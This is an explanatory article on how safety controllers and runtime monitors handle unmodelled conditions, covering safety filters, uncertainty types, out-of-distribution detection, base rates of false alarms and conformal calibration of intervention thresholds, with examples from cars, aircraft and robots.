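# How safety controllers should respond to conditions they cannot model

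## What a safety controller does and what it cannot know

A safety controller is a component that monitors another system's actions and can block, change or replace them to prevent harm. Aircraft, lifts, cars and industrial robots have safety controllers, and engineers now also use them to monitor machine-learned controllers whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in advance. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016 and his aircraft dived. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

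The decision to pull up depended on a model, in this case a prediction of the aircraft's recovery path and a stored map of the terrain. Every safety controller depends on a model, and every model leaves things out. An unknown condition is a state of the world that the model does not contain or predicts wrongly. Designers have to decide beforehand how the controller will respond to unknown conditions. Treating them as threats will interrupt a good deal of harmless activity, while ignoring them will let some real hazards through.

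### Monitor, fallback and rule for intervening

A safety filter is a safety controller that checks each proposed action and passes it, corrects it or switches to a fallback. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews designs from several branches of control theory and traces them to one structure with three parts. The monitor judges whether a proposed action is safe. The fallback policy can keep the system out of harm, starting from its current state. The intervention scheme determines what happens when an action fails the monitor's check.

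A car that must be able to stop before an obstacle has all three. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) uses such a car as an illustration and also mentions a racing car whose filter assumes dry asphalt. Combining the two gives an example simple enough to compute.

The fallback is full braking. On a level road, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. In their simulations, Borquez and Fisac set μ to 1.05 for the grip that the filter assumes and to 0.6 for a slippery track. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 19.4 metres with the assumed grip and 34.0 metres on the slippery track.

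The monitor takes the command that the driving software proposes, predicts the car's position and speed one control cycle later, and subtracts the stopping distance from the remaining distance to the obstacle. If the result is zero or more, the command passes. If it is negative, the intervention scheme discards the command and brakes.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose that full braking would stop the car in time from its present state. If the next command passes the check, braking will still work one cycle later. If it fails, the car brakes now, which works by assumption. So the car never reaches the obstacle, whatever the driving software proposes. Hsu and colleagues prove the general version, which requires the system to start in a state from which the fallback succeeds. The filter keeps the fallback available but may never use it.

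A state is therefore safe only if the system can still avoid a collision from it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

Designs differ mostly in the third part. The car above has a switch, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes most existing filters as binary in this way. Others solve a small optimisation problem at each step and apply the safe command closest to the proposed one. Some recent filters adjust how conservative they are while running. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same three parts beyond vehicles, to an AI system's outputs to people. There, the monitor evaluates a proposed output before it reaches the user.

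### What the model contains

In this literature "model" covers four things, and the car's filter can go wrong in any of them.

The first is the dynamics, a function that gives the next state from the present state, the action and a disturbance. For the car, this is the braking formula. The second is a bound on the disturbance, a set of values that must contain the effects of wind, worn brakes and errors in the formula. The third is a list of hazards, the states that the system must never enter, which Hsu and colleagues call the failure set. Somebody has to write that list, and the filter does not protect against anything missing from it.

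The fourth is perception. The distance to the obstacle comes from sensors and, in many current systems, from a neural network that labels what they detect. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors often rely on this estimate without checking it. They cite a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with no category for dogs, so the network has no correct label for a dog crossing the road. A filter could ignore labels and stop for every object that a laser detects, but Ferreira and colleagues judge that too conservative for a usable car. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists other requirements that a correct proof does not guarantee, including fresh state estimates, justified bounds on their error and corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out.

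### The operational design domain

The filter's guarantee applies where all these assumptions hold. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system's makers claim that its safety assumptions hold. The term comes from automated driving, and Hsu and colleagues quote a definition from that field that mentions "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain road features. Borquez and Fisac use the term more abstractly, for the assumptions that make the monitor's check valid, such as the dynamics, the disturbance bound and a given perception system. For the car, the domain would be "dry roads" in the first usage and "μ is at least 1.05" in the second. A dry road with loose gravel satisfies the first condition but violates the second.

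Regulators are also taking up the idea. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the UN working party on automated vehicles, covers operational design domains and performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

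A safety certificate is a proof that the filter keeps the system out of the failure set as long as the assumptions hold. When they don't hold, the proof no longer guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that the system will fail either. Suppose the car's road becomes wet, with μ at 0.6, and the filter is unchanged. The filter passes every command until 19.4 metres remain, then brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h, compared with 72 km/h without the filter. The filter brakes too late to prevent the crash but still removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy.

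An aviation experiment shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues turned a formal proof about aircraft trajectories into a safety controller for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They chose encounters in which a 2016 version of ACAS X gave advice that could lead a pilot who followed it into a near mid-air collision, even though safe advice existed. While sensor noise stayed within the proof's assumptions, the safety controller eliminated all of these near-collisions. Then they set the controller to expect noise-free tracking and fed it noisy data. The near-collision rate under these conditions was about 90% with ACAS X alone and about 45% with the controller added.

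That benefit is large but not guaranteed, and it depends on the choice of encounters. The improvement was 3.6% on 500,000 simulated encounters typical of US airspace, again with the unmodelled noise. It also helped that the designers had planned for broken assumptions. When no option was provably safe, the controller chose the one with the greatest worst-case vertical separation, a fallback that a plain switching filter lacks.

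Borquez and Fisac argue that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions no longer hold. The car has no friction sensor, and its readings on wet and dry roads can be much the same until it brakes hard.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The wet road is only one way for the car's model to fail. Four cases need separating, because they call for different remedies.

Ten stops from the same speed on the same dry road give ten slightly different stopping distances because gusts, bumps and brake temperature vary. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. For a given model, more data will describe the scatter better but will not remove it.

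Friction is different. The formula contains μ, which has a definite value on this road today, but the filter does not have that value. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the example of wheel diameter, which is uncertain when the vehicle starts and becomes less so as the vehicle takes measurements while driving.

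In the third case, the structure of the model is wrong because the formula assumes the same deceleration at every speed. In deep standing water, a fast car can ride up on a film of water and lose most of its braking force until it slows down, so no single value of μ makes the formula correct. Further measurements of μ would be inconsistent, and somebody would have to notice this and write a different formula.

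Finally, an event may be absent from the model. Suppose the designers have made the filter stop the car at red lights, and a police officer is waving traffic through one. The model has the correct friction, speed, distance and light colour, but it has no variable for an officer's gesture, so the filter stops the car. For the same reason, the filter would not stop the car at a green light where an officer was holding traffic.

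Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this last kind ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance, in the model, of some relevant aspect of the system. Their example is an astronomer's model of two planets that fails because there is a third. They distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, in which the modellers know what they lack, though they admit that the border is blurred. The flooded road is close to that border because engineers know about standing water in general, but this filter's model omits it.

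*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helpful but not crucial, since probability theory can combine both into a single estimate of risk. That is fair for the scatter in braking distances and for friction, but not for the officer, because a model that leaves out an event has no probability for it to include in the estimate.

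The same line roughly separates what a disturbance bound can cover from what it cannot. A bound can cover random variation that has limits. If the variation has a long-tailed distribution, the designer must accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability, so failures can occur even when every assumption is true. A bound can also cover an unknown friction value. If the designer assumes 0.6 everywhere, the car is safe on both roads, but at 72 km/h it must keep 34 metres clear where 19.4 would usually be enough. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) states that engineers must first identify the known sources of uncertainty and then find bounds for them.

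A safety controller can partly handle a model whose structure is wrong. Hsu and colleagues let the disturbance include overall modelling error, so a bound on the gap between predicted and actual motion covers the flooded road even if nobody has modelled how cars move on one. But someone has to know how large the gap can get, and the faulty formula is little help with that. Choosing an enormous bound doesn't solve the problem. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues describe the extreme, an "agnostic" model in which any state may follow any other. Such a model is never wrong, but it allows a crash to follow any action, so the filter cannot certify any action as safe.

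The example of the officer shows a further limit. A worst-case monitor scores an action by its worst outcome over all disturbances in the bound, so widening the bound cannot raise the score. It can make the monitor refuse more actions, but it cannot make the monitor permit an action it already refuses. A wider bound may therefore prevent some collisions that the designers did not foresee, but it will never get the car through the red light. Gansch and Adee place little hope in built-in tolerance for this kind of ignorance, and more in field observation after release, which lets developers find out what their model lacks.

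### Two errors, and what counts as overreaction

The car at the flooded road and the car at the junction make opposite errors. A missed hazard is a dangerous action or state that the controller allows. A false intervention is an override of an action that would have been safe. If the null hypothesis is "no danger", false interventions are type I errors and missed hazards are type II errors.

How many false alarms and missed dangers to accept depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS on fighter jets. A door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so designers tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing on a person. But one fighter pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off and lose its protection. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore rank "do no harm" first, "do not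 interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Techniques such as conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, can keep one of the two error rates below a chosen level under certain conditions.

Conservatism is how readily a controller intervenes. It can be measured by the share of safe actions the controller refuses or by the safety margin it keeps. A controller that is too conservative stops the machine from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic. A conservative controller can still be reasonable, but judging whether it is requires knowing how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad each would be.

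An overreaction is an intervention that causes more harm than it could be expected to prevent, given the evidence available to the system. Let H be the size of the harm the controller is trying to prevent, p its probability if the proposed action goes ahead, q its probability if the controller intervenes, and C the harm caused by intervening, including any new danger, such as a collision from behind. The intervention is an overreaction when C > (p − q)H. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an emergency stop and that stopping always prevents it. If one in 10,000 sensor readings of a certain type comes from a solid object, braking for such readings causes ten times as much harm as it prevents. If one in 100 does, braking prevents ten times as much harm as it causes, although 99 of every 100 stops will be false interventions.

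An intervention can be reasonable when made and still prove wrong in hindsight. If a car brakes for a large box on the road and the box turns out to be empty, that is a false intervention, but the car should still brake the next time. An unreasonable intervention can also turn out to be right. If a filter brakes at every shadow and one of them happens to contain a child, the lucky result does not make the rule a good one. Often no one can check afterward whether the original action was safe, because the controller overrode it before its outcome could be seen.

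Auto GCAS's developers use a test for nuisance recoveries that avoids hindsight. An automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins after an aware pilot would have acted. To find that moment, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Based on the results, a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover.

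An aware pilot may have evidence that the system lacks, which complicates the test. At the junction, the filter receives a red light and no information about the officer's gesture, so stopping is not an overreaction on that evidence. The decision to deploy the car without any means of recognising traffic police is still open to criticism, because the people who made it had far more evidence than the filter, including what they knew about how junctions work. The UN's draft regulation applies the human standard to the whole vehicle. It requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and such a driver would see the officer and go.

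## Whether an unfamiliar condition is a dangerous one

A filter meant to react to conditions missing from its model needs some sign of them, and the usual choice is unfamiliarity. An input is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" in the literature, when it is unlike the data that engineers used to build or train the system. A monitor scores how far each input lies from that data, and a high score serves as a warning. This method is attractive because nobody has to list the hazards beforehand.

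The argument for reading the score this way has three steps: learned models are reliable near their training data, they make errors far from it, and those errors cause harm. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on machine-learning models that can express ignorance, combines the last two steps when it warns that overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs can lead to erroneous and potentially harmful outcomes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) make the engineering argument that safety claims no longer hold outside the operational design domain, so a system needs a way to detect when it has left. They assign that job to out-of-distribution detection.

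Unfamiliarity removes a reason for confidence but does not by itself indicate danger. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for European roads that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Nobody has grounds to trust the car's reading of the sign, but the car may already be doing what the sign requires. A dangerous condition, such as a wet road, can also look familiar to the car's sensors.

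How strongly unfamiliarity indicates danger depends on probabilities. Whether a controller should be cautious even when the evidence is weak is a separate question, because it also depends on the downsides of caution.

### What makes a strange reading informative

Let D mean that the situation is dangerous and U that the monitor reports something unfamiliar. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives:

P(D | U) / P(not D | U) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(U | D) / P(U | not D)]

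The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If half of all dangerous situations and one in twenty harmless ones look unfamiliar, the ratio is 10, and an unfamiliar reading multiplies the odds of danger by 10. If dangerous and harmless situations look unfamiliar equally often, the ratio is 1, and the reading is no evidence either way.

A controller can therefore tell little from rarity alone about whether a condition is dangerous. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show this with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar readings are centred on 0 and readings from another source are centred on 2. Among familiar readings, −3 is about 12 times rarer than 2. But compared with the familiar source, the other source is about seven times more likely to produce a reading of 2 and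 roughly 3,000 times less likely to produce a reading of −3. A monitor that flags the rarest readings will flag −3 before 2, even though 2 is more likely to have come from the other source.

To avoid that mistake, the designer needs some idea of where the second curve lies, but there is no such curve for a condition that nobody foresaw. The designer has to assume that dangerous conditions look unfamiliar and that harmless ones mostly don't, and both assumptions need testing.

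### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs that the model gets wrong

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2023, separates two properties that the three-step argument treats as one. An input can be unlike the training data, and an input can be one that this particular network gets wrong, termed "out-of-model-scope". A photograph may have either property without the other.

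Guérin and colleagues used three public image collections: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They treated each collection as familiar to the networks trained on it and paired it with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three of these contained only classes for which the network had no label, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained images that an attack algorithm had altered to provoke mistakes. Testing the resulting 27 datasets with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

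The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They then scored this detector on how well it caught the network's errors, a task it was not designed for.

When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median of 18 scenarios. The rest were mistakes on ordinary images. The detector caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked, and a considerable proportion of the answers it rejected on those images were correct. It cannot reject correct answers on new classes, because a network with no label for frogs cannot classify a frog correctly.

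The 7% depends on how many new images the test contains, and benchmarks contain a lot of them. Suppose that a network mislabels 5% of familiar images and that one image in 100 shows something new. Out of 100,000 images, the network gets all 1,000 new ones and 4,950 of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of new classes would then catch 1,000 of the 5,950 errors, or about 17%, and the share would be smaller if new images were rarer.

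So models are less reliable near their training data than the argument requires. The claim that they err more often far from it is better supported. Guérin and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR10 on test images brightened by increasing factors. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Brightness factor | Correct answers | Errors, compared with original images |
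|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 3.1 times as many |
| 3 | 55.2% | 7.1 times as many |
| 4 | 37.9% | 9.9 times as many |

Errors rise steeply with distance from the training data. But if a monitor rejected every image at factor 2, the network would have been right on four out of five of them, and even at factor 4 it would have been right on nearly four in ten. The results don't identify a point at which an image becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the choice of boundary is subjective, whereas anyone with labelled images can check whether the network's answer is right.

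They also tested six real monitors. Two compare an image's internal representation in the network with those of the training images, and four use the network's output scores. The monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the representations of training images and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors but did not have that lead in detecting unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor by novelty-detection scores could easily pass over the one that catches the most errors.

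A small change to Outside-the-Box supports the same conclusion. Networks misclassify some of their own training images (127 of 50,000 for one network in the study), and a monitor normally treats those images as familiar and therefore safe. Guérin and colleagues left them out, so that "normal" meant "handled correctly". The monitor's boxes shrank, and the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios.

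One objection to their proposal that monitors should aim at errors directly is that this requires examples of errors with known right answers, and none exist for a condition that nobody has met. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, partly accept this objection. They hold that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous, but they still want designers to test a monitor against every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that catches one kind of error may miss another. The inputs they list include an overturned truck and, for a detector trained in summer, pedestrians in winter clothes.

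### What the detectors respond to

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions. Real detectors fall well short of this, and Li and colleagues argue that the cause is what networks are trained to learn, not poor engineering. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. When shown an aeroplane, it may find some of those features and classify it as a dog with high confidence. Its training did not require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different from both animals.

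Most detectors use one of two signals from such a network. Some measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a distance-based detector scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Other detectors measure how unsure the network is about which label to assign. They flag ambiguous images, including familiar ones that show several objects, and accept strange images that the network confidently mislabels. Li and colleagues ran such detectors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

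These networks were more recent and mostly much larger than those in the 2022 experiments, so size helps less than one might hope. Li and colleagues estimate that even with the largest network they tested, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, any detector working from the network's features would have an error of over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. Training networks to be unsure about a wide collection of strange images improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images, which the networks ought to handle.

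Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve this problem either, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data about cats and dogs it would vanish, even though the model could still encounter an aeroplane.

Recent writers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" should cover, and their disagreement affects how convincing the three-step argument sounds. Hodge and colleagues use the term broadly, to include a sign from outside the design domain, a rare sign that hardly appears in the training images, and a sign that appears in them but that the network failed to learn. Under this usage, the claim that out-of-distribution inputs cause errors is partly true by definition, because inputs the network failed to learn count as out-of-distribution.

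Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose separate monitors for inputs outside the design domain, inputs within the domain that differ from the training data, and signs that the network is mishandling an input. They argue that most detectors described in the literature as out-of-distribution detectors belong to the third group, because they inspect the network's internal features or its output. An anomaly in either could come from a strange input or from bad processing of an ordinary one.

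One study's test case is a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset it used lay inside the design domain as the study defined it, so a network trained on the whole set would have treated as familiar many images that its makers meant to exclude. The study's monitor for unfamiliar images measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and flags an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The study suggests a cut-off such as the most extreme 1%, which will cause false alarms because roughly 1% or more of ordinary images will cross it.

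### From a wrong answer to a harm

All these results count wrong answers, but a wrong answer does not necessarily cause an injury. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that stops the car for a pedestrian but only slows it slightly for a moving vehicle. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, the car may kill someone, whereas the opposite mistake makes it stop unnecessarily. A score that counts both mistakes equally is a poor measure of danger.

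The definition of an error can also be stricter than the definition of harm. Dario and colleagues count a detected runway as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of their combined area. They chose this threshold, rather than the 50% that most applications accept, because their application is safety-critical. An image with an overlap of 65% is therefore counted as dangerous even if the aircraft would have landed safely.

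They call an unfamiliar input a "threat", meaning that it could cause a failure, and add that many threats cause none because the network handles them correctly. Only some unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong outputs, and only some wrong outputs cause harm, but a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm for all of them.

### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

Even a much better monitor would raise more false alarms than correct ones if hazards were rare. Suppose a controller makes a million checks and 0.1% of the situations it meets are hazardous. A monitor that detects 99% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations would produce 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

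There are 1,000 hazardous situations, and the monitor catches 990 of them. There are 999,000 harmless ones, and 1% of those produce 9,990 false alarms. Of 10,980 alarms in total, 990 are real, which is about 9%. At ten checks per second the million checks take 28 hours, with an alarm every nine seconds on average. (Consecutive camera frames resemble one another, so in practice the alarms would come in clusters, but that does not make a larger share of them real.)

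An alarm still raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 99,000. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an emergency stop, as assumed earlier, a 9% chance of collision would amply justify braking. However, the calculation shows that an alarm does not mean there is probably a danger.

Better detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Catching every hazard would add only ten real alarms to the 990, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove almost 5,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%, the same as the rate of hazards. If hazards were rarer, it would have to be even lower.

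A likelihood ratio of 99 is also a generous assumption for a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested flagged 5% of familiar images and fewer than 40% of unfamiliar ones, a ratio below 8. Even if every hazardous situation were unfamiliar and every harmless one familiar, which is the best case for the argument, a monitor with those rates would give fewer than 400 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

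### Anomalous traffic and malicious traffic

Computer security faced this problem before robotics did. An intrusion detector monitors a computer network and warns of attacks. Some detectors check for known attack patterns, called signatures. Others use anomaly detection, which means they learn what normal activity looks like and report whatever departs from it. Anomaly detection applies the three-step argument to networks, with attacks in place of accidents.

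The weakness of anomaly detection is that it flags unusual activity, whether or not that activity is hostile. A software update, a new employee, a deadline and a change in a user's habits all produce unusual traffic. An intruder with a stolen password, meanwhile, will go undetected if he behaves like the account's owner.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that records a million log entries a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. Only one entry in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000,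 about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

He compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, and some were several orders of magnitude too high. A few of the other systems came close to meeting the requirement. He acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions, and there was little published evidence on anomaly detectors, so the comparison shows roughly how hard the problem is rather than a fixed limit. Erbacher et al. (2022) returned to his argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. They still found relatively high numbers of false positives and urged researchers to study false alarms as closely as real detections.

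A US defence evaluation that Axelsson reviewed shows why unfamiliar conditions cannot be ignored, and how a test can make a detector look better than it is. The evaluation ran signature-based detectors against simulated attacks. Detection fell sharply when the attacks were of kinds the detectors had not met, which is the usual argument for anomaly detection. False alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that this was because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and test but not the ordinary background traffic. The detectors would then never have met activity that was new but harmless, which is what determines P(U | not D).

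*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait before responding to a detector's signal. Because few users are hackers, even a good detector's signal may be more likely to come from an ordinary user than from a hacker. Waiting is an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring all of them, which makes the detector useless.

### Where unfamiliarity is strong evidence

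There are settings in which the likelihood ratio is high, and each supplies something that the general argument lacks.

Adversaries make unfamiliar conditions more likely to be harmful. Ordinary traffic might hit a gap in a model once in a million cases, but an attacker who has found the gap can hit it every time. Ferreira and colleagues mention attackers who paint black lines on a road so that a car's network takes them for lane markings. Such markings rarely appear by accident, so if the monitor can recognise them, an alarm is good evidence of danger.

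An intelligent attacker who knows that unfamiliar inputs raise an alarm will try to look normal, and image attacks often use changes too small for people to see. Axelsson adds that an intruder can gradually train a self-learning detector to treat his activity as ordinary. Although unfamiliarity is strong evidence of danger in adversarial settings, its absence is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

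A narrow safe region also raises the ratio, because it leaves few harmless ways to be unusual. The landing aircraft is nearly such a case. Dario and colleagues define the normal approach as a cone in which the aircraft descends at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, keeps within 4 degrees of the runway's direction and banks by no more than 10 degrees. If distance and angle are measured from the same point on the ground, the permitted band of heights is about 156 metres deep at three nautical miles and about 4 metres deep at the near end of the cone, 0.08 nautical miles out. Close to the ground, an aircraft outside the band will miss the runway unless it corrects its path soon.

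The cone describes normal landings and is not a proven boundary of safety. An aircraft that breaks off its approach and climbs away leaves the cone but is safe. There are few enough harmless reasons for leaving the cone that engineers can list them, which nobody could do for unusual events on a city street. Something similar may explain one of the better results in Axelsson's comparison, which came from a detector trained on the operating-system requests of a few privileged Unix programs. A program with a fixed job has fewer harmless ways to behave unusually than a person does.

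Modelling errors are more likely to cause harm when a system operates near a limit. Consider again the car at 72 km/h, approaching a stationary obstacle on a surface that its monitor flags as unfamiliar. With 100 metres to go, full braking will stop the car if the friction coefficient is above about 0.2. A wet road with a coefficient of 0.6 is therefore safe at that distance, even though the filter wrongly assumes 1.05. With 25 metres to go, the car needs a coefficient of about 0.82, so it would hit the obstacle on the wet road, although it would stop with more than five metres to spare on the assumed surface.

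The road surface is equally unfamiliar in both positions, so a monitor that scores only the camera image would give them the same score. To judge the danger, the controller also has to compare the remaining margin with the possible error in its model.

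## Calibrating the threshold for intervention

A monitor that scores danger needs a threshold, the score at which the filter starts refusing actions. If the designers choose it by intuition, nobody knows how often the filter will err. Calibration sets the threshold using recorded outcomes, but engineers use the word for two different things.

### Stated risks and error rates

In one sense, a monitor is calibrated if its risk estimates match how often the predicted events would occur. For example, 10% of the actions it rates as having a 10% risk of collision would end in a collision.

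The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the predictions into bins by estimated risk, find the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of cases that ended in harm, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a monitor assigns a risk of 10% to half of all actions and 60% to the other half, and the actual collision rates are 4% and 80%. The gaps are 6 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 13 points, or 0.13.

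A monitor can rank actions well and still misestimate their risks. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a network to predict collisions in simulated robot tasks, with and without a training term that rewards calibrated estimates. With the term, the probability that a random collision scored higher than a random harmless case was 0.88, and the expected calibration error was 0.04. Without it, the figures were 0.87 and 0.14. A monitor can also be well calibrated but useless for choosing between actions. About 11% of the cases in one of their test sets were collisions, so a monitor that assigned 11% to every action would have had almost no calibration error there.

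In the other sense, a threshold is calibrated if it keeps one kind of error, such as accepting a hazard, below a chosen rate. The scores do not have to be probabilities, because only their order matters. Doubling every score would make the risk estimates wrong, but the filter would make the same decisions once the designer recalculated the threshold.

The test for overreaction compares the loss from intervening, C, with (p − q)H, where p is the probability of harm from the particular action. Calibrated risk estimates can supply p, but a calibrated threshold cannot, because it gives only an error rate over many hazards.

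### The ranking argument

Conformal calibration is the standard way to set such a threshold. The designer collects hazards not used to build the monitor and scores each one for danger. With 199 hazards and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold and accepts the rest.

The next hazard brings the number of scores to 200. If it comes from the same source as the recorded hazards, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The filter accepts it only if it scores below the tenth-lowest recorded hazard, which would put it in one of the ten lowest ranks. The probability of that is 10/200, or 5%.

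*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the general rule for setting the threshold. With n recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, and a new hazard scores below it with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are uninformative. If the monitor gave every action a random number, a threshold at the tenth-lowest score would still let through only 5% of hazards, but the filter would also refuse about 95% of safe actions. Better scores give the same guarantee with fewer false interventions.

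The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 hazards that the designer might have collected. Any one set gives a threshold whose true miss rate is somewhat higher or lower. If the hazards are independent and the scores are continuous, this rate follows a Beta distribution, with a standard deviation here of about 1.5 percentage points. About one set in 25 would give a threshold that misses more than 8% of hazards.

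The guarantee also does not make misses independent of one another. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that this matters little to a single driver, who will probably never be in more than one collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because many of its cars could miss hazards at the same time.

### What a stricter level costs

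The designer chooses the permitted miss rate, α, and a lower rate makes the filter intervene earlier. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) tests this on a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. The user shows the filter an image of an arrangement to avoid, and the filter scores how closely the scene resembles it. The researchers calibrated the threshold on pairs of images they had labelled as matching, so that the filter would fail to recognise a new matching pair with probability at most α.

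One experiment calibrated two thresholds on the same data, with α at 0.1 and at 0.01, and replayed 15 recorded sweeps under each. The threshold has to cover 90% of matching pairs at 0.1 and 99% at 0.01. The stricter threshold has to include pairs that look less alike to the network, so more scenes count as matches and the arm has to stop sooner. Both thresholds kept the objects out of the forbidden region, and the stricter one left a wider margin.

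This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers plotted the paths without giving distances. It also doesn't test the guarantee, since 15 sweeps would all succeed about a fifth of the time even if one in ten failed in the long run. The guarantee covers only the similarity score, but the filter acts on a learned forecast of how close the scene will come to the forbidden one. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the forecast and assume that the forecast's errors are small. In a separate car simulation calibrated at α = 0.005, the fallback still entered the forbidden area in 8% to 12% of runs that started from states where entry was avoidable.

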